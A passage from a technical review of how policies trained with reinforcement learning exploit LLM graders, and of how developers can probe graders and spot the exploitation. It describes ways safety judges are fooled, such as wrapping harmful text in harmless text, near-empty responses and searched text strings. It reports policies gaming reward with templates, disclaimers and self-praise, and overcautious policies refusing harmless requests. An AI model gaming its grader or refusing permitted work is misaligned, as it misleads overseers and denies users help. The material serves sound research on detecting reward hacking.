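The effect was much larger in the first test, where the responses were otherwise identical. Larger judges agreed with people more often than smaller ones from the same family, but they were not consistently more robust, so agreement with human labels is a poor guide to robustness. Padding and a friendly closing offer had little effect in the realistic test, and an invented source either had no effect or made the judges less favourable.

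These judges chose between responses. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest that narrower questions, such as whether a response contains misinformation, might work better, but they did not test this.

Restyling a whole response is another surface edit. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite responses as stories and had people label the stories. The new labels all matched the originals. One safety judge, the HarmBench classifier, missed 12% of the harmful responses in their original form and 36% when they were rewritten as stories.

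Newer graders do better on surface edits but still miss many changes of substance. *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that makes both kinds of edit, checks them with a separate model and reruns the grader. In one experiment, graders decided whether solutions to school mathematics problems were correct, and the researchers planted faults only in solutions the grader had accepted. Two models wrote the edits, and the ranges cover the edits from both.

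| Grader | Accuracy | Verdicts that flip on regrading | Verdicts that flip after a surface edit | Planted faults detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96–97% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 41–55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98% | 0.3% | 0.3–0.6% | 49–68% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 90–91% | 0.4–0.7% | 3.6–3.9% | 9–10% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right 98% of the time and almost never reacted to a surface edit, yet it accepted between a third and a half of the solutions with planted faults. Some of those faults may not have been real. The model's detection rate changed by 19 points depending on which model wrote the faults, so a person should also check a sample of the edits.

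A developer needs both tests, because a grader that gave every response the same verdict would never change its verdict after a surface edit. Similarly, when the same graders scored conversations from 1 to 10, Gemma 3 4B was the most stable under surface edits but detected the fewest planted faults.

The grader's instructions should be tested in the same way. In an audit of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on those conversations, Hassell and colleagues found that reordering the rubric without changing its content flipped 15.9% of verdicts, compared with 4.0% when they graded again with the same rubric. The opposite test keeps the response fixed and changes the definition, for instance by counting a disclaimer followed by an answer as refusal instead of compliance. If the verdict stays the same, the grader is probably using its default definition of refusal instead of the one in the rubric. *Safety is Contextual,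 LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges and found that verdicts were unlikely to change when the safety definition differed from the judge's default.

Reading the grader's explanations helps only a little. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024) planted errors in responses and found that the grader's explanation sometimes mentioned the error while the score stayed the same.

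### Combining the two tests into one number

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, use matched pairs to judge whether a particular response earned its score through format or content. They make five edits of each kind and calculate

$$G = \frac{\Delta_{\text{fmt}}}{\Delta_{\text{fmt}} + \Delta_{\text{cnt}} + \epsilon}$$

Here Δfmt is the average fall in score when only the format changes, Δcnt is the average fall when only the content changes, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A response with *G* above about 0.6 counts as suspicious. In their example of a legitimate summary, Δfmt is 0.08 and Δcnt is 0.15, so *G* is about 0.35.

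A developer would do better to report the two score changes separately, because the ratio *G* is harder to interpret. Akter and colleagues describe *G* as lying between 0 and 1, but in their example of exploitation the score rose when the content changed (Δcnt = −0.12, Δfmt = 0.31), which makes *G* about 1.6. Their content edits also include paraphrases, which shouldn't lower the score of a good response.

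They combined *G* with two other signals and compared the results with human labels on 1,200 examples from four tasks, using two judges. Averaged over the eight combinations of task and judge, about 72% of the flagged cases were real exploitation, and the method caught about 76% of the real cases. The headline figures of 74.2% and 78.6% match the results for the best combination, summaries judged by GPT-4. Exploitation was most common in the safety and refusal task, at 21% with GPT-4 as the judge.

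The study also found that surface edits sometimes change a response's meaning. Automatic checks compared each edited response with the original, but people considered the two equivalent in meaning only 87% of the time. If one edit in eight changes the meaning, the grader could be correct in every case behind a 5% flip rate, so someone has to read the flipped pairs to identify any errors.

### An invented example: "refuses" and "hedges"

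Suppose a grader's false-positive rates on the gold set are 1% for "refuses" and 3% for "hedges", rates most developers would accept. "Refuses" means the response withholds what the user asked for. "Hedges" means it makes a specific claim, marks it as uncertain and says why.

For each proposition, the developer makes surface edits to 200 responses that lack the property and that the grader correctly rejected. The developer also removes the property from 200 responses that the grader correctly accepted. All the figures in the table are invented.

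| Edit | Correct verdict afterwards | Wrong verdicts, "refuses" | Wrong verdicts, "hedges" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, graded again | No | 1% | 2% |
| Add a heading | No | 1% | 2% |
| Add an opening apology | No | 9% | 2% |
| Add a boilerplate disclaimer | No | 4% | 31% |
| Add a claim to have refused or hedged | No | 6% | 12% |
| Add the requested content after the refusal | No | 14% | – |
| Replace the specific doubt with a general caution | No | – | 38% |

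The apology flips the verdict on "refuses" in 18 of 200 cases. In the locked-flat example, the response with the instructions won only when the verdict on "complies" was also wrong, so the developer checks that verdict for the same 18 responses. It is wrong for three of them, or 1.5% of the 200 (95% interval 0.5% to 4.3%). This rate is low, but training could reinforce whatever those three responses have in common, so the developer writes more responses like them before deciding.

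The 31% average for disclaimers understates the risk because one wording works far better than the others. The developer tested five wordings on 40 responses each, and they flipped 2, 4, 6, 12 and 38 verdicts. At the average rate, training should favor real hedges, which the grader accepts 90% of the time. But the last wording succeeds 95% of the time, so training can favor it instead. With those acceptance rates in the earlier example, disclaimers eventually grew from 2% of responses to most of them.

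With only forty responses, the interval is wide, from about 84% to 99%, and the wording ranked worst of the five partly by chance. The developer should test that wording on new responses. If the rate is still this high, "hedges" is not ready for training with this grader, despite its 3% error rate on the gold set.

### Responses written around known errors

Edits can only produce responses close to the originals, so the next step is to write new ones. If the gold set doesn't already include failing responses for the six patterns of undeserved credit, the developer should write them now, varying the topic and wording.

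When a proposition describes a fault, the policy gains if the grader misses it, so the developer can test the grader by hiding the fault among harmless material. Eiras and colleagues did this by placing harmless answers before and after each response. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses that four safety judges missed.

| Judge | Original response | Rewritten as a story | Surrounded by harmless text |
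|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 2 | 12 | 100 |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4 | 2 | 28 |
| HarmBench | 12 | 36 | 12 |
| ShieldGemma | 50 | 70 | 90 |

WildGuard, which Kim and Kim used as a refusal grader, was the most accurate judge on the original responses, but it missed every harmful response once harmless text was placed around it. HarmBench was unaffected by this edit, but it missed 94% when the researchers appended a much longer harmless text. Adding only a request to rate the response as safe had almost no effect on any of the four judges. There were only 50 harmful responses, so each one changes the miss rate by two percentage points, but sampling error can't explain the rise in WildGuard's miss rate from 2% to 100%.

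The developer should also include responses with almost no content, because graders can accept them as correct. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this weakness when a training run collapsed and the policy began writing only short, generic openings. They then tested ten such responses, including single punctuation marks, on graders that compare an answer with a reference. On one set of general questions, Llama-3-70B accepted these responses 66% of the time on average, GPT-4o accepted them 10% of the time, and o1 and Claude 4 each accepted them about 1% of the time.

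An empty response raises a different problem for the proposition "withholds what the user asked for". The response does withhold it, so a grader that accepts the proposition is correct, and the rubric needs another proposition to keep empty responses from being rewarded.

Probes should use exactly the grading prompt that training will use. Zhao and colleagues found that the grader Omni-Judge accepted the ten near-empty responses 20% of the time on average. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, tried the same ten responses on the same grader and set of questions, and found that it accepted at least one of them on fewer than 1% of the questions. The most likely reason is that the two teams set up the grader differently.

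### Letting a model search for errors

People can't think of as many adversarial responses as a policy model will produce during training, so a developer can use a model to generate more. The developer gives the model the proposition, its rulings and a few failing responses that the training grader has accepted, and asks for more. The training grader scores each candidate, and a reference grader scores the ones it accepts. A person then gives a final label to any that the reference grader rejects. The developer adds the confirmed errors to the model's instructions for the next round.

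Li and colleagues found that searching for adversarial responses can work much better than picking them by hand. They searched for short pieces of ordinary text that would make a grader accept a wrong answer, mostly to mathematics questions. They avoided the gibberish that earlier automated attacks produced, since a policy would be very unlikely to write it. They tested six general-purpose graders on four question sets, and in 22 of the 24 combinations the search found text that worked on more than 90% of questions. The ten hand-picked responses did about as well as the search on one question set, but their average success rates on the other three were 54% to 72%.

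Part of this advantage comes from having more attempts. A grader counted as fooled on a question if any piece of text worked, and the search sometimes supplied hundreds. The median piece worked on about 30% of questions. In these tests, the text was the entire response. When the researchers instead appended it to a wrong solution, which is closer to what a policy might write, the average success rate was 58% for Omni-Judge, 27.5% for Llama-3.2-3B and at most 23% for the Qwen and Gemma graders.

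Resisting a fixed list of adversarial responses is weak evidence that a grader is robust. In this study, Omni-Judge resisted the hand-picked responses almost completely, but text found by searching against other graders fooled it on at least 96% of the questions in three of the four sets.

Searches also produce false alarms. When Li and colleagues searched directly against Omni-Judge, they found 526 apparent successes, but 491 contained the correct answer, so the grader had been right to accept them. Counting hits without checking them would have made the error look 15 times as common as it was.

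A grading error that the search finds matters most if the policy might produce responses that trigger it. In Egashira and colleagues' work, the model that never wrote the trigger word never exploited it. The developer can look for similar responses among samples from the starting policy, but finding none in a few thousand samples doesn't guarantee that training won't lead to them.

### Previewing training with the grader's favourites

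In the last probe, the developer samples many responses to each prompt from the policy itself, has the grader score them, and keeps the one with the highest score. People then label only the selected responses, so sampling more responses per prompt doesn't require more labels. Like training, this selection favours responses that the grader scores highly, but it doesn't update the policy.

In the earlier hedging example, the policy writes real hedges 20% of the time and confident claims with a disclaimer 2% of the time. Suppose the grader outputs a probability instead of a yes-or-no verdict, and gives 0.95 to every confident claim with a disclaimer, 0.90 to every real hedge and 0.01 to everything else. A confident claim with a disclaimer then gets the highest score whenever there is at least one among the *n* sampled responses, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

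| Samples per prompt | Favourite is a real hedge | Favourite is a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% |
| 4 | 55% | 8% |
| 16 | 71% | 28% |
| 64 | 27% | 73% |
| 256 | 1% | 99% |

The preview looks like a success with 16 samples, because real hedges have more than tripled, but the problem is visible with 64. The developer should therefore label the grader's favourites at several sample sizes and watch for the point where the grader's score keeps rising but the share of favourites with the property falls.

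Yes-or-no verdicts would not show this. If the grader accepted 95% of disclaimers and 90% of real hedges, many responses would tie for the top score, and picking one at random would give a disclaimer about 9% of the time at any sample size. The preview needs a finer score, such as the grader's probability or the total reward from a rubric with many propositions.

Even a large preview can't show where a long training run will end. Gupta and Joshi cite a theoretical result that, as the number of samples grows, the accuracy reachable by selecting among them depends on how the grader ranks the very few responses it scores highest, which small samples rarely contain.

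Glaese and colleagues used the same selection step to improve Sparrow's answers. The system generated eight candidates and showed the user the one with the best combination of preference and rule scores. People preferred Sparrow's responses more often with this step than without it, which suggests that the responses its graders scored highest were still good at eight samples.

### Probing the policy: Sparrow

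Sparrow's best-known tests probed the policy rather than the grader. People tried to make Sparrow break one rule at a time, and the final version broke the rule in 8% of these conversations.

Here the person writes the user's side of the conversation and succeeds by getting a bad response, whereas a developer probing a grader writes the response and succeeds by getting a wrong verdict. A policy can do well on the first test while its grader does badly on the second. Sparrow's 8% measures how often determined people could get a bad response, not whether the rule classifier would have detected it.

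The two kinds of probing can still share material. Sparrow's rule classifier learned from these conversations, so people's attempts to break the policy also gave the grader difficult examples. A developer can run the grader on every conversation in which a person found a violation. Each one it passes is a false negative, found without anyone having to write a new adversarial response.

Sparrow also shows the value of probing one proposition at a time. Glaese and colleagues compared 538 conversations aimed at specific rules with 540 aimed at harm in general. Participants were more likely to elicit a violation of a rule when they targeted it, even though those probing for general harm could see the full list of harm rules. The difference was especially clear for financial advice, which people seldom thought to try unprompted. Coverage also mattered in training. For several rules, including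 those on stereotypes and medical advice, training did not make Sparrow more resistant to probing. The team had collected less data on these rules to protect its raters' well-being.

### Errors that probes miss

Each probe covers only some kinds of response. Akter and colleagues' format test caught 76% of exploitation that depended on format, but only 12% to 18% of three kinds that didn't: confident falsehoods, flattering agreement with the user, and invented citations. Tracking whether the judge's scores still matched human scores caught 67% to 71% of these, but that requires human labels during training.

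A search also misses errors that both graders share, because it discards any response that the reference grader accepts too. If both graders mistake a general caution for a specific doubt, the search will report no error. Shared errors are common. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, the errors of nine leading models were so closely correlated that together they provided about as much information as two independent judges. In another, a policy trained against a reasoning model learned to write responses that also fooled the stronger judge used to check it.

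Using a reference grader from a different developer may reduce the errors that the two graders share, but only human labelling can measure those that remain. People should label a random sample of the candidates that both graders accepted, working from the written definition and without seeing either grader's verdict. As with a gold set, finding no errors in 300 candidates would suggest that the rate of shared errors is below about 1% among candidates that both graders accept.

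## What exploitation looks like in training runs

The proxy reward can rise because the policy is improving or because it is learning to trigger the training grader's errors. To distinguish the two, researchers regrade the policy's responses with a reference grader at checkpoints throughout training. In an exploited run, the two scores usually rise together at first, then the proxy reward keeps climbing while the reference score levels off or falls.

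### Weak and strong graders on the same prompts

In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues published four main training runs. Most of their measurements come from work at the data company Scale AI. All four runs trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, two on about 12,500 medical prompts and two on about 19,800 science prompts. For each subject, GPT-4o-mini graded one run and GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with the reference panel much more often, graded the other. The weaker grader is a realistic choice because training requires grading every response and GPT-OSS-120B costs considerably more to run.

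Every 25 steps, the policy answered 300 test prompts. The training grader and a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same responses against the same rubrics. When GPT-4o-mini was the training grader, the reward it gave rose sharply in both subjects, while the panel's reward rose much less and then levelled off. The two rewards stayed close when GPT-OSS-120B was the training grader.

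The gap between the two rewards includes errors that the grader was already making before training. To isolate what the policy is currently learning, Mahmoud and colleagues look only at credit that is new since the previous checkpoint. Their exploitation rate is the weighted share of that credit which the whole panel rejects:

$$E(t) = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N_{i,k}\,J_{i,k}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N_{i,k}}$$

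The sums run over every criterion *k* of every prompt *i*, and *w* is the criterion's weight. *N* is 1 if the training grader credits the criterion at checkpoint *t* but did not at the previous one. *J* is 1 if all three panel members reject the criterion at checkpoint *t*.

Take the patient who asks about check-ups after a stent procedure, with an invented rubric of five criteria.

| Criterion: "The response..." | Weight | Credited at last checkpoint | Credited now | Panel members that accept it now |
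|---|---|---|---|---|
| states how often to attend | 1.0 | No | Yes | 3 |
| asks for the patient's location | 0.7 | No | Yes | 0 |
| explains why schedules vary by region | 0.7 | No | Yes | 1 |
| uses plain language | 0.3 | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| lists symptoms that need urgent care | 1.0 | No | No | 0 |

The newly credited criteria have a total weight of 2.4. The panel unanimously rejected only the one about location, so the exploitation rate is 0.7 / 2.4, or 29%. The credit for plain language is also undeserved, but it doesn't count toward the rate because it isn't new. The explanation of regional schedules doesn't count either, because one panel member accepted it. If two rejections out of three were enough, the rate would be 1.4 / 2.4, or 58%.

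| Subject | Exploitation rate with GPT-4o-mini | Exploitation rate with GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the weak-grader runs, about two thirds of the new credit in medicine and three quarters in science went to criteria that all three panel members rejected. The six patterns of undeserved credit, such as giving credit when only half of a two-part criterion was met, kept roughly the same proportions throughout training, but the policy triggered them more often.

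Using a larger policy did not reduce exploitation. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak grader, using the 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5 as policies. The larger policies gave better answers, as measured by reward from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

The exploitation rate counts credit gained but ignores credit lost. The policy writes a new response at each checkpoint, so some criteria will gain or lose credit by chance. Once real improvement slows, chance gains make up a larger share of new credit, and they probably fall on borderline criteria, where the grader is least reliable. Part of the rise in the exploitation rate could therefore come from this slowdown rather than from more exploitation. The two reward curves don't have this problem, and they also diverge.

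Mahmoud and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds because they count a credit as undeserved only when all three panel models agree. That holds only if the models rarely share a mistake. The unanimous verdict matched medical experts' labels hardly better than GPT-OSS-120B did on its own, so some of the 15–21% in the strong-grader run may be the panel's errors. This matters less for the weak grader, where the main evidence is a 26-point rise measured by the same panel.

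### How much the policy lost

Later training against the weak grader did little to raise the panel's reward. In the 7B medical run, the panel's reward peaked at step 250 of 475. Across the three policy sizes, the panel's reward at the checkpoint with the highest training reward was less than 2% below its peak.

The reversal was clearer on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues tested the medical checkpoints on 1,000 of these conversations, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The policy trained with the weak grader peaked at 0.2925 at step 200 and fell to 0.2773 by step 450, losing a quarter of what it had gained. The policy trained with the strong grader reached 0.3190 at step 350 and stayed close to that level.

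Even the weak-grader policy kept three quarters of its gain, so it finished well above its starting point. A developer who compared only the first and last checkpoints would conclude that training had worked and miss the better policy from the middle of the run.

Responses also grew longer in the medical runs, where their average length increased 4.1-fold under the weak grader and 2.8-fold under the strong one. Judges who compared responses without a rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, found that overall quality fell by 2.26 points under the weak grader and 0.95 under the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points under the weak grader and 0.31 under the strong one. The loss was at least twice as large under the weak grader in both domains. The smaller loss under the strong grader fits the earlier finding that these rubrics reward content far more than they penalise mistakes.

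Each of these settings had only one run. The results agree across subjects and policy sizes, so they are unlikely to be due to chance, but we don't know how much the exact figures would vary between runs.

### The same divergence with other policies

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar divergence in the baseline runs for its test of a remedy. The policies were Qwen3 models of three sizes, and GPT-4o-mini was again the training grader. Every 20 steps, the researchers tested each policy on prompts and rubrics from outside the training data, using HealthBench's hardest questions for medicine and ResearchQA for science, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference grader.

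This replication is only partly independent. Most of the team also works at Scale AI, one researcher co-wrote both papers, and both groups took their training rubrics from the same collection. The policies, the reference grader and most of the test material differed.

In the 8B medical run, both scores rose until about step 240, when the reference score peaked at 31.2%. Over the next 360 steps, the training grader's score climbed to 72% while the reference score declined, and the gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. In science, the reference score fell 21.5 points from its peak, to about 46%. The table compares each policy's best reference score with its average over steps 400–600.

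| Policy | Medical, peak | Medical, late average | Science, peak | Science, late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.9% | 23.2% | 63.2% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 19.8% | 16.3% | 50.3% | 34.4% |

In every run, reward on the training prompts averaged between 93% and 98% over those late steps, so the developer's main dashboard would have looked excellent.

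The medical declines are small and may be partly due to chance. Each peak is the best of about 30 evaluations, so it is partly luck. Elsewhere in the paper, two 4B medical runs with the same settings ended about three points apart, as large a gap as the 8B model's decline. However, all three medical runs declined, and the drops of 16 to 22 points in science are hard to attribute to chance.

Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in the reference grader can't explain why one curve falls while the other rises, because it would shift the grader's whole curve up or down. Their argument doesn't rule out a bias that grows as the policy's style changes. If Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave lower scores to a format that the policy was gradually adopting, the reference score would fall even if the content stayed the same.

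The individual verdicts and the responses make that explanation less likely. At step 600, the 8B policy's training grader accepted 87.7% of the medical criteria that describe desired properties, while the reference grader accepted 48.7%. The two graders disagreed in both directions: 41.5% of the criteria were accepted only by the training grader, and 2.5% only by the reference grader. In science, the figures were 43.4% and 0.1%, so almost all of the disagreement in both domains was over-crediting. Some of that imbalance is inevitable late in training, because a grader that rejects only about 12% of criteria can't wrongly reject many.

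Late in training, the responses were mostly templates of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which met criteria about structure but added little content. Yang and colleagues attribute this to generic criteria such as "well-organized", which appear in the rubrics for many prompts. A template that satisfies one of these criteria earns reward on all of those prompts, whereas a good explanation of a particular disease earns reward on only a few.

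Every late science response also reached the length limit, so some of the fall in the reference score may come from answers that stopped before reaching the required content. The training grader still credited about 90% of the criteria in these responses.

### Planting a known error in the grader

In an ordinary run, researchers have to work out afterwards which errors the policy exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this by adding an error of their own. Their environment, CHERRL, calculates the reward as

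$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\,b$$

*J*clean is the score, between 0 and 1, that Qwen3.5-27B gives the response against its rubric. A second copy checks for one planted feature and sets *b* to 1 if it finds the feature and 0 if it doesn't. In the main runs α was 0.5, so the feature added half a point to the clean score. The policy, Qwen3-4B, trains on the total, while the researchers can track the two parts separately.

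Wang and colleagues planted four preferences: particular words, a warm closing, self-praise and a fixed three-part format. They tested each on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, an instruction-following dataset, for eight settings in total. They counted exploitation as starting at the first training step where the bonus for the preferred feature noticeably changed the average reward and that feature was common among the highest-scoring responses. Because any single cut-off would be arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations of cut-offs and used the starting step that came up most often.

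The policy exploited the planted preference in six of the eight settings. In these runs the total reward kept rising while the clean score fell or levelled off. The policy did not exploit warm closings on VerInstruct or the three-part format on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suspect these features were too rare in their settings for the policy to discover them in time. That would fit the arithmetic experiments, where a model that never wrote "python" never exploited it. Nobody has checked whether longer training would change the result.

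The table lists the six exploited settings in order of onset. The final column gives the trained policy's score on HealthBench or, for VerInstruct, on IFBench, an instruction-following test.

| Dataset and planted preference | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, warm closing | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench, phrases such as "feel free" | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
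| VerInstruct, words such as "empower" | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct, three-part format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |

Without a planted preference, training raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 and the IFBench score from 31.7 to 33.3. Every run in which the policy exploited the grader ended with a lower score. Self-praise took the longest to appear but lowered scores the most. A run can look healthy for 400 steps and still end well below its starting score, as both policies did with self-praise.

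### Why some shortcuts appear early

Wang and colleagues explain the differences in onset with an odds ratio, which compares how often a feature appears in good and poor responses:

$$\text{OR} = \frac{g/(1-g)}{h/(1-h)}$$

Here *g* is the share of good responses that have the planted feature, and *h* is the share of poor ones that have it. A response counts as good if its clean score is above 0.5. If 20% of good responses and a third of poor ones contain self-praise, the odds are 0.25 and 0.5, so the ratio is 0.5. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in good responses.

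They measured the ratio over the first 60 steps, before any exploitation began. Features with a low ratio tended to appear later. One likely reason is the hitchhiking described earlier, in which rewarding good responses also reinforces whatever tends to accompany them. The policy then writes the feature more often and so receives the bonus more often. If the feature mostly appears in poor responses, the clean score discourages it until the bonus outweighs this effect.

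The evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests. There are only six settings, and the pattern depends heavily on the two with self-praise. Wang and colleagues also repeated two of the other settings with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, and concluded that the relationship held at every bonus size. But in their figures for these runs, the setting with the higher odds ratio was exploited later both times. With the smaller bonus, the three-part format on VerInstruct had an odds ratio of 0.88 and exploitation began at step 316, while "feel free" on HealthBench had a ratio of 0.79 and exploitation began at step 133. With the larger bonus, the ratios were 0.95 and 0.87, and exploitation began at steps 262 and 70. The odds ratio may still help to compare shortcuts within one dataset, but developers shouldn't use it to predict when exploitation will begin.

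The size of the bonus also affected when exploitation began. For "feel free", it began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0.

After onset, a shortcut seems to spread faster the more easily the policy can produce it. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B for each feature directly, it used the right words every time, added a warm closing 99% of the time and praised itself 95% of the time, but it produced the three-part format in only 66% of attempts. The format was also the only exploited shortcut that did not spread rapidly in the 100 steps after onset. It took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of responses, whether the bonus was 0.3 or 1.0, while "feel free" went from 20% to 60% in 18 to 29 steps.

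This makes errors triggered by stock phrases the first ones for a developer to fix. If a grader mistakes an opening apology for a refusal, a policy could find the error early and exploit it quickly, because such apologies are easy to write and common in correct refusals. Errors triggered by a complicated format are harder to exploit, but probably less so for a policy more capable than Qwen3-4B.

CHERRL makes exploitation easier to see than it would be in practice. A real grading error rarely adds half a point to every response containing a certain phrase, and it usually affects one proposition among many. The clean score also comes from a language model, so the policy might exploit that score too. Two of the researchers graded a sample of responses by hand, and their scores differed from the clean score by 0.095 on average.

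### Refusals

There is much less evidence on refusals and hedges than on medical and science criteria. The runs below show which behaviours became common, but not how much of the reward came from wrong verdicts, because none included a comparison through training between the verdicts on a proposition such as "refuses" and those of a reference panel.

The most relevant experiment is OpenAI's test of grader size. Mu and colleagues trained the same medium-sized policy four times with Rule-Based Rewards, changing only the size of the grader. The four policies avoided disallowed content about equally often, but the smaller the grader, the more harmless requests the policy refused.

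This fits the ranking errors measured before training. The smallest grader's error rate was 5% on hard refusals but 33% on requests the model should answer. A policy trained with that grader would get a fairly reliable signal about how to refuse but a poor one about when to refuse.

Refusal style, the share of dangerous requests that received an ideally worded refusal, was good with the smallest grader, worse with the middle sizes and good again with the largest. Mu and colleagues suggest that the smallest grader mainly encouraged refusing, so the policy learned to refuse well. The middle graders could teach it to refuse less often but not with good style, and the largest could do both.

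The policy trained with the smallest grader was safe and declined politely, and its problem appeared only on harmless requests, so a developer who tested only dangerous requests would have seen little wrong with that grader. The evaluation also has a weakness, because the largest grader scored the policies' test responses. If that grader makes systematic errors, the policy trained with it could have learned to exploit them and then benefited from them in the evaluation.

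The team's most extreme case of over-refusal was the policy mentioned earlier, which refused every harmless request in the evaluation set and got a perfect safety score. In the human rankings used to train its reward model, refusals appeared as good examples three times as often as they appeared as bad ones, and the reward model scored a refusal of a harmless request almost as highly as a helpful answer. Safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training set.

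To correct this, the researchers replaced one of the weaker responses to each harmless request in the data with a refusal from a list of about 50. The new policy no longer refused everything, but it was still overcautious. When asked for the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball, it apologised and said it couldn't assist. In a blind evaluation by members of the team, it refused 15.3% of harmless requests, compared with 3.0% for the policy trained with Rule-Based Rewards and 1.9% for one trained only to be helpful.

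This reward model gave each response a single score, so its results are not direct evidence about verdicts on propositions, but the same problem could arise with a proposition grader. A policy can give a short refusal to any request, so it can easily learn to refuse when a refusal earns barely less reward than a good answer. A grader that often missed refusals of harmless requests would remove much of the difference between the two rewards.

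### Hedges and abstentions

None of these runs closely matches the earlier hedging example, in which boilerplate disclaimers displaced real doubts. The warm closings in CHERRL are also stock sentences that a policy can attach to any answer, but the researchers deliberately introduced the reward for them. Mahmoud and colleagues note that a policy can satisfy criteria that ask for a disclaimer by adding a boilerplate one. They suggest this as one possible reason rubric scores rose while quality fell, but their analysis doesn't establish the cause.

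There is better evidence on abstention, where the choice of grader can determine whether a policy answers at all. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on factual questions with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. It compared a language model grader with a rule-based string-matching check. The table shows how the policy handled a set of test questions when given documents to consult. The abstention figures are 100% minus the other two columns.

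| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Trained with the language-model grader | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| Trained with string matching | 0.0% | 3.6% | 96.4% |

String matching tends to reject correct answers in unexpected wording, and under this reward each of these false negatives earns −1. Suppose the policy answers correctly with probability *p* and the checker accepts a share *q* of correct answers. Answering then earns *pq* − (1 − *pq*) = 2*pq* − 1 on average. Abstaining always earns 0, so answering has the higher expected reward only if *pq* is above one half.

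Before training, the policy was right on about 53% of the questions it tried to answer. At that accuracy, abstaining would give a higher average reward than answering if the checker rejected more than about 5% of correct answers. The policy could still gain by answering only the questions it was sure of, unless the checker rejected more than half of its correct answers. The near-total abstention suggests that the checker rejected roughly that many, although the policy may also have learned to abstain in general before it could tell which questions it was likely to get right.

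In the arithmetic experiments, systematic false negatives only delayed learning, because the models could find another way to write a correct answer and had no other way to earn reward. Here the policy could safely answer "I don't know" instead. The checker correctly classified that as an abstention, so this isn't exploitation in the strict sense, because the policy was avoiding the grader's errors rather than profiting from them. The result could still mislead a developer who tracked only wrong answers, which fell from 43.5% to 3.6%.

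A policy can also abstain too often when the grader makes no mistakes. In *TruthRL*, the size of the penalty for abstaining mattered as much as the grader. When Wei and colleagues scored abstentions at −1, the same as wrong answers, the policy abstained on only about 0.2% of the same questions. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) varied the reward for abstaining more systematically, while keeping the rewards for right and wrong answers at 1 and −1. It used multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, which a program can mark reliably.

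If an abstention earns *r*, the policy should answer only when its chance of being right is above (1 + *r*)/2. The table compares this break-even point with how often two trained policies abstained.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Break-even accuracy | Granite-3.3-2B abstained | Qwen3-4B abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

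The break-even point explains most of the pattern. With four options, a random guess is right 25% of the time, so abstaining gains nothing when its reward is −0.5. Granite was right on 47% of the questions before training, a little below the break-even point for an abstention reward of 0, and after training it abstained on most of them. Qwen was right on 67.5% and kept answering more often. The test set had only about 100 questions, so many of these percentages could be off by several points, but the difference between the two policies is too large to be sampling error.

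A sudden rise in abstentions is therefore a reason to check the reward values before attributing it to grader errors. If the policy's accuracy is below the break-even point, a perfect grader would produce the same behaviour. If its accuracy is well above that point and it abstains on nearly everything, the grader is probably rejecting correct answers.

A low abstention rate is just as ambiguous. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite wrote "I don't know" in only 0.03% of its responses before training. Jha and colleagues then trained it with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, and it never abstained on the test problems, even though it got a third of them wrong. They attribute this to a lack of exploration, since the algorithm can't reinforce a response the policy almost never produces.

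## Monitoring a run and auditing the trained model

A developer can't tell from the reward curve when to stop a run. In all four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the training grader's score was highest at or just before the final checkpoint, even in the two runs where the reference panel's score had peaked long before. To catch exploitation during a run, a developer needs a second measurement that the policy isn't trained to raise.

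### Regrading at checkpoints

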